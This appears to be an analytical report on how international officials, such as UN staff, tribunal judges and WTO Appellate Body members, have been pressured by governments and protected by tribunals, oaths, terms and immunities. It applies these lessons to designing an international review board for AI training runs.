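*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which future managers could sign a truth-telling oath before a game that let them send another player a false message. Dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, though the evidence for this overall drop was weak (one-sided p = 0.07). The oath worked much better against selfish lies than against lies that benefited both players. A reviewer who shades her judgement to help her country may see this as a service to others, so an oath may restrain her less.

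These games match the secret breach fairly well, because participants could cheat without consequences and many were honest anyway. In other ways they differ greatly from a review board. Participants stood to gain only small sums, and no government was threatening their careers or families. They also chose whether to cheat within minutes of taking the oath. Cheating required them to state a false number, whereas a reviewer judging whether a training run is safe can lean towards her government's view without saying anything she knows to be untrue. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to wording an oath, but they are poor evidence of how much it would achieve under pressure.

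Before each vote, an AI review body could have every member write out and sign a statement that nobody from her government has contacted her about the request under review, or list any contacts. A frightened or disloyal reviewer could sign it falsely. But investigators would then have to prove only that the contact took place, which is much easier than proving why she voted as she did.

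## The United States loyalty investigations of UN staff

Between 1952 and 1986 the United States government investigated the loyalty of Americans who worked for the UN, or wanted to, and reported its doubts to their employers. Those already on staff had signed the oath of office and could take their employer to a tribunal, so their cases show how these protections worked together against a determined home government. The government mostly questioned whether they should have their jobs, rather than telling them how to do the work.

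### The Senate hearings and Trygve Lie's dismissals

Soon after taking office, Trygve Lie, a Norwegian and the UN's first Secretary-General, asked the American government to help him find well-qualified Americans. It declined because it did not want to appear to influence his choices. Liberia's delegate quoted Lie's account of this at the UN General Assembly's *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). By 1949 Lie was asking the American government for loyalty clearances, over the objections of the Soviet Union, Canada and staff groups, according to the US National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to the FBI's files on the programme.

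In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee on internal security began questioning American staff of the UN. Secretary-General Trygve Lie linked this to the Korean War and to growing fears of communist infiltration. The senators held hearings from October and asked witnesses whether they were or had ever been members of the Communist Party. More than a dozen refused to answer, citing their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. According to Lie's administration, most of the Americans involved in the hearings had come to the UN from US government jobs with nothing adverse on record.

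Lie ended the contracts of temporary staff who had refused to answer questions, put permanent staff who had refused on leave, and asked a former US attorney general, a British lawyer and a Belgian lawyer for advice. They reported in November 1952 that he should not employ any American he had reasonable grounds to believe was engaged, or was likely to engage, in subversion against the United States. They also thought that pleading the Fifth Amendment created a suspicion of guilt that made someone unfit for UN service. Lie gave the permanent staff a few days to change their minds and dismissed those who did not.

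The lawyers' second point was weak because, under American law at the time, a witness who admitted Communist Party membership could lose the right to refuse further questions, such as demands for friends' names. Innocent people, and people who had left the party years before, therefore had good reason to say nothing.

Because Lie dismissed staff for refusing to answer questions, he could say that he was acting on his own grounds and not on instructions from Washington. But the senators chose whom to question and what to ask, so in practice they had a large say in who lost their jobs.

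### How Executive Order 10422 worked

President Harry Truman turned these inquiries into a permanent system on 9 January 1953, less than two weeks before he left office. The text in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of every American whom the UN employed or was considering.
2. The Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal hiring, checked the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police. It also consulted schools, former employers and referees.
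3. If this turned up anything "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full investigation. For internationally recruited staff it did so in every case.
4. A regional loyalty board offered the person a hearing if the FBI's report was derogatory, and a review board heard appeals. They decided whether there was a "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government.
5. The Secretary of State passed the finding to the Secretary-General, who decided what to do about it.

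The State Department could also forward derogatory information at any stage, even before the person had been able to answer it. Relevant conduct ranged from sabotage and espionage to "sympathetic association" with any group the Attorney General had labelled subversive. A later amendment narrowed the association criterion to knowing membership with intent to further the group's aims.

In June 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the regional boards with a single International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board of at least three federal officials. The board issued its findings as advisory opinions. Other organisations could join the system by agreement, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did so that year.

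The order formally respected Article 100, since its preamble recognised that the Secretary-General alone was responsible for choosing staff, and he could ignore the Board. In practice, the UN put no American on its payroll until the investigation was over, according to congressional testimony cited by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania in *Hinton v. Devine* (1986). By 1963 only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds under the programme, but in "many instances" the UN had decided not to select someone for that reason.

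The order probably did most of its harm to rejected applicants, who are hard to count. They were not staff, so they generally had no access to an administrative tribunal, and they might never learn why they had been turned down. Blocking applicants is more effective than pressuring serving officials, because a government does not need to press a reviewer to change her vote if it has already kept people like her off the staff.

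Lie also let FBI agents question and fingerprint American staff inside UN headquarters. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded him in April 1953, ended the arrangement that November. According to the National Archives, the International Monetary Fund and WHO would not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files. An organisation could therefore accept the loyalty checks and still refuse at least this part of the process. The investigations found very few people with communist ties. In 1975 the FBI said that the main subversion problem at the UN was Russian nationals, not Americans.

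### Eleven awards and the International Court

Twenty-one of the Americans whom Lie had removed appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which ruled in August 1953. Eleven won, nine lost, and the tribunal sent one case back for further consideration. All nine who lost held temporary contracts, which the Secretary-General could end whenever he judged it to be in the UN's interest. The tribunal would not overrule that judgement without proof of an improper motive.

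Permanent staff were safer, because the Secretary-General could dismiss them only on grounds listed in the staff regulations. The tribunal held that relying on a constitutional right before a national inquiry was not serious misconduct. It ordered the UN to reinstate four of the staff who had won their cases. Hammarskjöld declined, as the tribunal's statute allowed, and the tribunal awarded them money instead. The awards to all eleven who won totalled $179,420, according to the General Assembly's resolution on the dispute.

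The United States objected to paying the staff who had won their cases. In December 1953 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had the right to refuse payment. That month the Assembly also widened the Secretary-General's power to dismiss permanent staff, adding lack of integrity and facts from before their appointment as grounds. This made it harder for staff dismissed later to win their cases.

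The Court answered on 13 July 1954, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse on any grounds to give effect to the tribunal's awards. It first reasoned that the tribunal was a court and not an advisory committee, because its statute calls its decisions judgments and makes them "final and without appeal". The Secretary-General signs employment contracts on behalf of the whole organisation, so a judgment against him binds the whole organisation, including the Assembly.

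States opposed to payment had three main objections. The first was that the Assembly might have had no power to create a tribunal that could bind it, because the Charter does not mention one. The Court replied that the power was implied, since the UN is immune from suit in national courts and an organisation meant to promote justice could hardly leave its staff with no court at all. The second was that a subordinate body could not bind the body that created it. The Court said that the Assembly had not lent the tribunal any of its own functions, since judging staff disputes was never one of them. The third was that the Assembly controls the budget. The Court held that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to refuse debts the organisation already owes.

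The Assembly accepted the opinion that December. It paid the awards from a special fund financed by the UN's internal levy on staff salaries, apparently to spare the United States a direct contribution. The opinion is the strongest protection to come out of the affair, because a majority of governments can no longer cancel a tribunal's award by withholding the money. But the Court noted that the Assembly could change the tribunal's statute for the future. The Assembly did so in 1955, letting member states start a process for challenging judgments. That process lasted until the 1990s.

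### Duberg and Leff at UNESCO

The same pressure reached UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency in Paris. Its Director-General, Luther Evans, was an American and a former Librarian of Congress. In 1954 the Loyalty Board sent questionnaires to Americans on his staff and then came to Paris to hold hearings. Several refused to take part, including two officials, Duberg and Leff. UNESCO had promised another contract to staff whose fixed terms were ending and who met its standards. Evans refused to renew these officials' contracts, saying that staying away from the Board fell short of the integrity he required.

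UNESCO staff take their complaints to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which ruled against Evans in April 1955. In Duberg's case it held that a Director-General's discretion over renewals has limits, and that he must not help carry out one member government's policy. It also held that refusing to answer one's own state's questions about loyalty was not evidence of a lack of integrity towards UNESCO.

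The tribunal gave its most far-reaching reason in similar terms in both cases, and Tavadian quotes the version in Leff's. The tribunal reasoned that if Evans helped the United States in this way, he would have to help any of UNESCO's 72 member states that accused one of its nationals of disloyalty, and impose the same penalties. All officials would then face "uncertainty and insecurity prejudicial to the performance of their duties". Liberia's delegate had made much the same point in the Assembly two years earlier, when he said the Secretary-General could not have a different personnel policy for each nationality.

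This argument would carry over well to an AI review body because it does not depend on the official being innocent or the government being malicious. If the head of such a body dropped an American reviewer because Washington doubted her loyalty, he would have no principled reason to refuse when Beijing doubted the loyalty of a Chinese reviewer. After enough such requests, only reviewers acceptable to their own governments would remain.

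UNESCO's governing board challenged the judgments before the International Court of Justice, which upheld them in 1956. But UNESCO could comply by paying compensation, and Duberg, Leff and the others received money instead of new contracts.

### Ozonoff and Hinton in the American courts

The judgments at the UN and UNESCO left the order in force because neither tribunal had authority over the US government. The programme ran for another three decades, until two Americans sued in US courts.

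David Ozonoff, a doctor, had written a monograph for WHO after a full FBI investigation in 1970. WHO wanted to hire him again, but only after a new loyalty check, so he sued. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that he could sue even though nobody had refused him a job. The court reasoned that anyone hoping to work for WHO would read the order requiring the check as a list of things to avoid saying or joining, and that this was already an injury.

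Under the order, "advocacy" of sedition or revolution counted against a person. The Supreme Court had held that the government may punish such advocacy only when it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action, and that vague political tests for jobs violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government replied that the Board's findings were only advisory, but the court hearing Ozonoff's case thought an applicant with an adverse finding would very probably not get the job. It also rejected the government's foreign policy argument because Ozonoff was a doctor whose work was "technical and scientific, not political". It limited its ruling to people applying to WHO.

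William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written books about China, advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia. He passed the loyalty check in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 his clearance stalled for about twenty months, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization did not hire him. He sued, and received a clearance within days of a court conference. He continued the case and won in April 1986.

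The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order. The judge found that it never defined "derogatory information" or "loyalty". The order also let officials send accusations to an employer before the person could reply, and did not require anyone to check their accuracy. He also objected to a clause about serving another government's interests while working for the United States, because it could cover someone who had merely lost a policy argument in the State Department. An AI expert who had argued inside government for a limit on training runs could face the same charge.

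In its defence, the government argued that the checks stopped an organisation from being misled into believing that a particular American on a balanced team was "fairly representing the interests of the United States". Under Article 100, an American official is not supposed to represent those interests at all. The argument treats every official as a delegate of his or her country, much as Khrushchev had in 1960. The judge rejected it as a test of political orthodoxy.

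He also barred the government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen", according to Roy (1986), *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*. Roy cites a motion to drop the appeal, so the order never reached a higher court in this case.

### The order's status and recent American demands

Nobody seems to have formally repealed the order. *Executive Order 10422* (1953), as published by the Office of the Federal Register, includes amendments up to 1978 and shows no revocation, and copies of the federal regulations still contain the rules of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board. The order is best described as unenforceable. The injunction rests on how it was written, and neither court decided whether a president may screen Americans for such jobs at all. The judge in Hinton's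 case expressly left room for a narrower order.

An order aimed only at AI reviewers would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge. Both courts said the government had not shown why it needed to investigate people like Ozonoff and Hinton, and the judge in Hinton's case added that it had not identified which positions were sensitive. A government could easily show why it needed to investigate someone who sees the details of advanced training runs. It could also replace the vague tests with specific questions about foreign contacts or the handling of classified information.

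Recent American demands have mostly been tied to funding. In March 2025 the BBC reported that the US budget office had sent aid organisations, including UN agencies, a questionnaire asking them to confirm that they did not work with bodies linked to communist or socialist parties or to "anti-American beliefs". The following year Adam Kaplan, a deputy inspector general at the US aid agency USAID, told a House subcommittee that his office was investigating UN staff for ties to Hamas. Jewish Insider's *USAID inspector general's office investigating U.N. staff for Hamas ties* (2026) reports that Kaplan complained that USAID's vetting had exempted UN staff and that UN agencies took between six months and two years to answer requests for information. He wanted future awards to the UN to require access.

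Alleged links to an armed group are a much stronger reason to investigate someone than their political opinions, and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees had itself dismissed nine employees over possible involvement in the attacks of October 2023. But a funding condition can cover staff of every nationality, most of whom have no First Amendment claim. It also presses the organisation to supply the information, whereas the 1953 order left most of the work to the FBI.

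The US government is also interested in who runs the UN. JNS's *US has discussed need to continue UN reforms with sec-gen candidates* reports that Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that discussions with candidates for Secretary-General were under way and that the United States was more assertively "inserting qualified Americans into key leadership positions". Other powers lobby in the same way. The choice of Secretary-General matters here because so much depended on who held the office in the 1950s, when, under the same Charter, Lie admitted the FBI and Hammarskjöld removed it.

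### What the remedies were worth

The rules were most effective at protecting money already owed to staff, and did little to keep them in their posts. The UN took back none of the four whom its tribunal had ordered reinstated, and the UNESCO staff who won at the ILO tribunal left with compensation. The oath did not visibly help the dismissed staff. Lie and Evans both cited the high standards expected of international officials as a reason for removing staff. They thus used a duty meant to protect officials from their governments to justify dismissing people whom a government distrusted.

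The final remedy came from the home state's own courts, which could provide it because the First Amendment binds the president. A reviewer from a country without independent courts could not expect the same, and even Americans waited 33 years. The international remedies were quicker but still far too slow to protect a decision. The staff whom Lie dismissed in December 1952 had no assurance of payment until two years later, whereas an AI board might rule on an exemption request within weeks. If a reviewer lost her place just before the vote, the training run would be finished before a tribunal could award her two years' salary.

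## Secondment, pay and reappointment

A government that dislikes an official's work can often end it without accusing her of anything. It can refuse to extend her secondment, stop her pay or nominate someone else. These steps infringe no immunity, and they look ordinary because secondments and terms end anyway.

### What a loan gives the home government

Under UN staff law, an official on secondment has a post to return to with her original employer and keeps her claims to promotion and a pension there, according to a 1964 definition that the UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* (1990) repeats. Both employers and the official must agree to the secondment, and documents must set out its terms and length.

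Article 100 normally bars the Secretary-General from letting a government decide whom he employs, but a genuine secondment creates an exception. The lending government is a party to the secondment, so he must take its decision into account when the secondment comes up for extension. That government can therefore lawfully remove the official each time her contract expires. In 1974, in the case of Levcik, a Czechoslovak official, the tribunal held that without a proper secondment, the UN cannot use a government's decision to justify its own.

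The UN was reluctant to test that limit. It had extended Levcik's contract for a few months against Czechoslovakia's wishes, then assured the government that this was an exception and that close consultation remained its rule. Meron's *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976) adds that the UN did not seem to seriously consider eastern Europeans living abroad unless their governments had put them forward.

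### Why the Soviet Union kept its nationals on loan

The Soviet Union insisted that its nationals work for the UN only on fixed-term contracts, on loan from the government or Soviet institutions. Theodor Meron, a legal scholar, describes the results in *"Exclusive Preserves" and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat* (1991). Soviet nationals were under-represented for years, so the UN reserved many posts for them. When one fell vacant, the Secretary-General chose a successor from a very short list drawn up in Moscow. In the mid-1970s only one Soviet national had a permanent UN contract.

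Fear of defections partly shaped how Moscow staffed the UN Secretariat. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the UN Secretariat* (1985), Moscow sent few people before 1954, partly because it thought the status of international civil servant would tempt them to stay abroad. Later it sent many more but rotated them on short contracts between UN jobs and posts in Soviet ministries, so their careers depended on the ministries' approval.

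Moscow also controlled their pay. Soviet officials handed their whole UN salary to a clerk at the Soviet mission, who gave them back what a mission employee of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. The committee estimated that this brought in about $20 million a year from some 800 staff. It traced the practice to the early 1960s, when the ambassador in Vienna complained that recent graduates in international organisations earned three times as much as he did. When staff left, the mission also took what they had paid into the UN pension fund.

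US intelligence agencies prepared this report for the committee during the Cold War, so its estimates should be treated with caution. But its claims about instructions match the account of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet under-secretary-general who defected in 1978. According to the press report *Spying at the U.N.*, he wrote that he often attended morning briefings at the Soviet mission and received explicit instructions about his UN job.

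A good international salary does not by itself make an official independent. Soviet officials at the UN had generous salaries but did not control the money. In 1988 Moscow announced that its nationals could take long-term UN contracts, but by mid-1990 only 5 of the 190 Soviet nationals in posts subject to geographical quotas were career staff.

### Yakimetz and the need for Soviet consent

Vladimir Yakimetz joined the UN's Russian translation service in 1977 on a five-year contract and later moved to a planning office. The UN then extended his contract to December 1983, and his new letter of appointment described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. On 8 February 1983 his superior told Yakimetz that he planned to request a further extension for him. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day and resigned from his Soviet posts the day after that.

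The Secretary-General barred Yakimetz from the UN's headquarters and later said this was to avoid disruption. The UN refused to renew his contract, and he asked for a career post. A 1982 General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years of good service to "every reasonable consideration" for one. In a letter of 21 December, the UN replied that his position differed from that of most staff because he was on secondment. An aide to the Secretary-General told the *New York Times* that Soviet consent had been essential and that "the Soviets refused".

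Yakimetz lost his case at the Administrative Tribunal in June 1984. The tribunal held that he had no right to expect a renewal, because his last contract was a secondment and needed Soviet agreement. A career post would have been a new appointment, which the Secretary-General could legally offer despite a Soviet refusal. But the Secretary-General could also decide how to consider Yakimetz's request, and the tribunal accepted his assurance that he had considered it.

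After the loyalty cases, the General Assembly created a procedure that let a committee send disputed tribunal judgments to the International Court of Justice. The United Nations reported that staff and states had made 92 requests by 1994, of which three reached the Court. The Court upheld the tribunal each time. In May 1987 the judges agreed unanimously that the tribunal had not avoided the question of a legal obstacle, although its handling of it was "not entirely clear". By eleven votes to three, they found that it had made no error about the Charter. The summary by the United Nations (1987) shows that the majority took a narrow view of its task. The Court would not retry the case, and it left the tribunal to decide whether to believe the Secretary-General.

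Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented, and his argument is stronger on the facts. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1987) points out that the letter of 21 December ruled Yakimetz out because of his secondment. The UN later claimed to have considered him, but neither the tribunal nor the Court could produce any evidence that it had. Schwebel also doubted that the UN could have been considering Yakimetz for a career appointment while barring him from its cafeteria.

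Yakimetz also complained that a government had put pressure on the Secretary-General, breaking its promise in Article 100 not to try to influence staff. The Court found no evidence of this and added that the tribunal could not have ruled on a state's conduct. An official whose government gets her contract ended can therefore win only by proving that the organisation acted wrongly.

### Three Chinese reporters who refused to hand over their pay

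Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao proved this three years later. They were verbatim reporters, who write up the record of UN meetings, and had trained on a UN course in Beijing. They joined in 1984 on five-year contracts marked "on secondment from the Government of China". In May 1989 their department recommended Qiu and Yao for the probationary contracts that lead to a career, and in June it recommended Zhou.

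In August, however, the UN asked China to extend the three loans for two years. China agreed to extend them only until the end of December and said it would name successors. All three had spoken out against their government, and two of them said openly that they had protested against its treatment of that year's student demonstrations. They also said they had refused its repeated demands for their salaries, and that three colleagues recruited at the same time were having their contracts extended. The UN let the three on loan go on 31 January 1990.

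The UN's reasons were that Chinese diplomats had to trust the people who recorded their speeches, that political hostility would disrupt the office, and that career posts would upset a rotation system on which the Beijing course depended. The tribunal found no complaint about the reporters' work, no sign of hostility and no evidence of a threat to the course. It said the UN was judging the reporters on "imputed intentions".

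The tribunal also found that the three had never been on secondment. Nobody had produced documents showing secondment terms or a post in China to which they could return. Before the course, one had worked for a state export company, another had taught English and the third had been a student. The UN therefore should not have asked China's permission or obeyed its refusal, and it had breached Article 100 by doing so. The tribunal ordered career appointments for all three, or three years' net base pay each instead of the usual maximum of two. It did not rule on the salaries surrendered to the Chinese mission, because that claim had not gone through the proper steps.

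According to Knox (1991), the UN gave career posts to the applicants in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*. This came less than four months after they lost their jobs and was a better result than the winners of the 1950s cases got.

Still, the tribunal accepted that staff could rotate between China and the UN if the loans were properly documented. A government therefore only had to create a real post and put the terms in writing to regain its lawful say. Knox notes that the UN usually recorded a loan from a government with a remark on the letter of appointment, so the ruling threw doubt on many of these loans. Around 500 professional staff were on loan from governments at the time, about 430 of them from just seven states.

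An AI review body could avoid this by not letting anyone on secondment vote on exemption requests. The board member on leave from a national laboratory would then have to resign from the laboratory before voting. If the body needs her too much to require that, it can at least adopt a rule that only the board can end her term early.

### Salary supplements and free staff

Governments sometimes add to the pay of their nationals at the UN, often because the UN pays less than their own civil service. The UN's staff regulations have long forbidden staff to accept any payment from a government. In 1987 the UN's lawyers applied the same rule to medals. They told a staff member whose government had nominated him for the French Légion d'honneur that he could accept it only after leaving the UN.

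The United States found a way to supplement its officials' pay without breaking the rule. Meron explains that a federal employee who transferred to an international organisation could receive the difference between the two pay packages, but only after leaving the organisation and returning to government service. This gave her a financial reason, while still in post, to stay on good terms with the government.

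Governments can also lend staff to the UN and pay their whole salaries. In the 1990s the UN used several hundred of these "gratis personnel", many of them military officers whom richer states had lent to its peacekeeping department. Developing countries objected that they could not afford to do the same, and that the practice gave a few states extra influence outside the normal recruitment rules. In September 1997 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to phase the arrangement out quickly, with narrow exceptions for urgent needs and for specialist skills that the UN lacked.

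Ending these loans left UN headquarters short of military staff. In 2000 a UN panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi counted only 32 officers there giving military guidance to 27,000 troops in the field. The International Atomic Energy Agency still accepts experts from member states free of charge. An AI review body would be under even more pressure to do so, because engineers who understand large training runs are scarce and very expensive. It could let borrowed engineers test and analyse models, as long as none of them votes or drafts the decision.

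### Watson, Hillman and Bustani

In the same year, 2002, two senior officials lost their posts after the United States turned against them. One was Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist who had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, since 1997. The United States had backed him for the post and he worked in Washington, so it was the closest thing he had to a home government in that role. In a February 2001 memo, the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House whether he could be replaced at the request of the United States. The following year the Bush administration declined to nominate him again and supported Rajendra Pachauri of India. Watson stood anyway and lost by 76 votes to 49.

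The memo does not prove that the company's wishes decided the election, since many developing countries had their own reason to want a chair from a developing country. Watson had no claim to bring before any tribunal, because losing an election is not a legal wrong.

Jennifer Hillman's case is a clearer example of home-government pressure. She was the American member of the Appellate Body, the seven-person panel that heard appeals in World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes. Members served four-year terms, renewable once. In 2011 the US government told Hillman, a former general counsel in its own trade office, that it would not support her for a second term. Reappointment needed the consent of every WTO member, so the US could block it alone. The government gave no detailed public reason, and many trade lawyers saw the decision as a penalty for joining rulings against American anti-dumping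 duties, tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices.

Five years later the United States used the same power against another country's national, blocking a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and publicly objecting to rulings in which he had taken part. The other Appellate Body members warned in a letter that tying reappointment to particular cases would damage trust in the system. From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members left to hear appeals.

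José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, also came under pressure from a state other than his own. Member states had re-elected him unanimously in 2000 for a term running until May 2005. The United States, the organisation's largest contributor, accused him of mismanagement and asked for his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was preparing the case for war.

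According to press reports, the United States first asked Brazil to recall José Bustani, the Brazilian director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, although Brazil had no power to do so. In March 2002 a motion of no confidence in the executive council fell short of the required two-thirds. In April a special conference of member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the votes of fewer than half the states taking part were enough to remove him.

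Bustani complained to the ILO tribunal, which ruled in July 2003 that his dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that it could not do so if member states could end the term whenever they liked. He received his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had held it for a year.

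Tavadian recommends that organisations forbid dismissing staff at a member state's demand. That would protect ordinary staff, but it would have done little for Bustani, because the member states themselves voted to dismiss him. To protect someone in his position, a treaty would have to limit its members' power of dismissal, for instance by allowing removal only for serious misconduct found by an independent panel.

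### Do officials favour their own countries?

All three cases are about people who lost their posts, so they cannot show how often officials who kept theirs have leaned towards their governments. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in voting records and budgets.

Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), analysed judges' votes in disputes between states since the Court began work in 1946. Judges voted for their own country about 90 per cent of the time, whereas a judge with no connection to either side would be expected to support any given party about half the time. When their own countries were not involved, judges tended to favour states with similar wealth and, to a lesser extent, similar political systems. The study used statistical controls, but few cases involve a judge's own state, and some of the judges in those cases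 were ad hoc appointments, whom the Court's rules allow a party to choose if it has no judge of its nationality.

Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) examined cases where judges of the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. Voeten found no evidence that judges favoured their country's allies or culturally similar states. Judges differed mainly in how far they thought an international court should defer to governments. Those from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to find against their own governments. But he found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their governments.

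Research on international administrations has looked at who gets the jobs and where the money goes. *Who runs the international system?* (Novosad and Werker, 2019) tracked the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented, and countries that invested more in diplomacy were better represented. The study could not show whether these officials favoured their home countries.

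*Towards the Greater Good?* (2018), by Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider, comes closer to that. It studies the EU commissioners in charge of agriculture, who controlled the largest fund in the EU budget. While a country's national held the post, its share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, worth €850 million a year. Its share had not been on a different path beforehand, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the rise. Commissioners are politicians nominated by governments, so ordinary staff may well behave differently. The LSE blog post on national experts at the European Commission found that even staff on loan were surprisingly independent, though that conclusion relies heavily on the experts' own accounts of themselves.

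### Telling pressure from sincere agreement

A judge may vote for her own country because she fears for her next appointment. She may also share its legal tradition, or have read more of its newspapers, and honestly find its case better. Or her government may have picked her because she already agreed with it, and so never need to contact her. A figure like 90 per cent is consistent with all of these explanations.

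Voeten's result on careers helps to separate conviction from dependence as sources of judges' bias. If judges sided with their governments purely out of conviction, it should make no difference whether they needed another term or a job at home. Voeten found that it made some difference, which suggests that at least part of the bias comes from dependence, though it does not show that any government issued a threat. Conviction clearly matters too, or judges from formerly socialist countries would not have been so hard on their own governments.

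Secure terms and pay make a reviewer less dependent on her government, but they have no effect if she sincerely agrees with it. In that case the useful protections are mixed panels and a rule that nobody judges a request from their own country, though the nine-member board has already shown the drawback of that rule. At the International Court, each side in a dispute can have a judge of its nationality, so the two biases roughly cancel out. An exemption request usually has only one applicant, and nothing guarantees that the panel will include a rival's national to offset the applicant's.

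### Dunoff and Pollack's trilemma

In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that a court cannot fully have independence, accountability and openness about individual votes at the same time. By accountability they mean mainly that governments can decide whether to reappoint a judge. They base the argument on the design of four courts and on interviews with current and former judges.

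A government can punish a judge for a vote only if it knows how she voted and controls something she wants, such as reappointment. If votes are public and terms are renewable, both conditions hold, and judges will feel the pressure. Hiding individual votes or ending reappointment would protect their independence, but the first reduces transparency and the second reduces accountability.

| Court | Term | Individual votes | What gives way |
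|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Public | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years, once only | Public | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | Secret, with a single judgment | Openness |
| WTO Appellate Body, until 2019 | Four years, renewable once | Separate opinions allowed but anonymous | Openness |

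Hillman's case is a problem for the argument that anonymity protects judges, because she lost her second term even though the Appellate Body did not reveal who had written a separate opinion. A government that cannot see a judge's vote can still punish her for the court's rulings, or for the absence of any dissent in its favour. Anonymity makes the punishment less accurate, but on a small panel that may not protect judges much.

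The trilemma also assumes that reappointment is the main thing a government controls. Dunoff and Pollack write about courts, whose judges are often near the end of their careers. A 35-year-old engineer on an AI review board will need work for another 30 years, and if her votes are public, her government may remember them long after a single term ends.

### Single terms, secret votes and protected pensions

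A single non-renewable term would have left no opportunity to drop Hillman, and it is the cheapest of these protections. It also covers cases where a third state wants a member removed. The UN war-crimes judge Aydın Sefa Akay, whom his own government in Turkey had prosecuted, was not reappointed in 2018. But the body would lose good members as well as bad ones, just as they have learned the job. A term of seven to nine years would reduce this problem.

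Single terms do not stop a state from blocking appointments, which is how the WTO's Appellate Body ended. The Statute of the International Court of Justice partly addresses this problem by keeping judges in office until they are replaced. Under a similar rule, a government that blocked new appointments would keep the existing reviewers in place.

Secret votes protect against bribes as well as threats, because a government cannot check how a reviewer voted. If the board announced only that it had refused the request, each of the two reviewers from the applicant's state who voted against it could let her government believe that she had supported it. Secrecy fails when the vote is unanimous or a colleague reveals how she voted. It would also protect a reviewer who had quietly obeyed her government, and make it harder for the public to detect a pattern of voting along national lines. The board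 could reduce these problems by publishing full reasons for each decision without names, and by giving the votes to an inspector who may use them only to investigate a complaint.

A pension from the organisation helps a reviewer do without her government's favour, but only if she can keep it. To prevent her government from collecting the money, as the Soviet mission did, the organisation would have to pay her personally, in a country of her choice, and refuse any request to transfer the pension to her government. Her home state might still tax the pension or seize it once it reached a bank there.

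A pension is too distant to matter much to a younger reviewer, and an income for the first few years after her term would help her more. The EU pays former commissioners an allowance for up to two years while they look for work. An AI body could pay for longer and, in return, forbid former reviewers to take jobs with their own government or with any developer whose request they had judged. But the ban would put off candidates who want to return to a laboratory, and they may be the best able to judge a training run.

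## Immunity against the reviewer's own state

A reviewer with a long term and a safe pension can still face a criminal charge at home, or a lawsuit from a developer whose training run she opposed. Immunity from legal process prevents courts from hearing such cases if it holds against her own government.

### Functional and diplomatic immunity

Suppose a developer sues a reviewer for defamation because her report called its training run unsafe. If she has functional immunity, the court should dismiss the case, because she wrote the report as part of her job. That immunity would not protect her if she injured a cyclist while driving off duty. An ambassador who did the same could not be tried in the country where he was serving, because he has diplomatic immunity. *Whistleblowers of the United Nations* (Stoyanova, 2024) describes diplomatic immunity as near-full, since the 1961 Vienna Convention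 on Diplomatic Relations rules out detention and criminal prosecution unless the diplomat's own country waives the protection.

Diplomatic immunity offers little protection against a home government, since diplomats remain answerable to the state that sent them. The Vienna Convention also gives a diplomat who is a national of the host country immunity only for official acts. The head of an AI review body might have diplomatic immunity in every other country, but her own state could argue that on its territory she was immune only for official acts.

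### What staff, experts and weapons inspectors get

The main rules for the UN are in the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), which most UN members have joined. The Convention covers only the UN, so a separate AI review body would need its own treaty, but the drafters would probably start from this text.

Section 18 makes staff immune from legal process for everything they say, write or do in their official capacity. It also exempts their UN pay from tax, frees them from national service, and lifts immigration restrictions for them and their dependent relatives. It contains no general ban on arresting them.

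Section 22 protects experts on mission more strongly than staff in some ways. States may not arrest or detain them during their missions, and the text does not limit this to charges connected with their work. Their papers are inviolable, so police may not search or seize them. Their immunity for official words and acts expressly continues after the mission. But experts get no exemption from tax or national service. Staff can travel on a UN laissez-passer, while experts get only a certificate that they are travelling on UN business.

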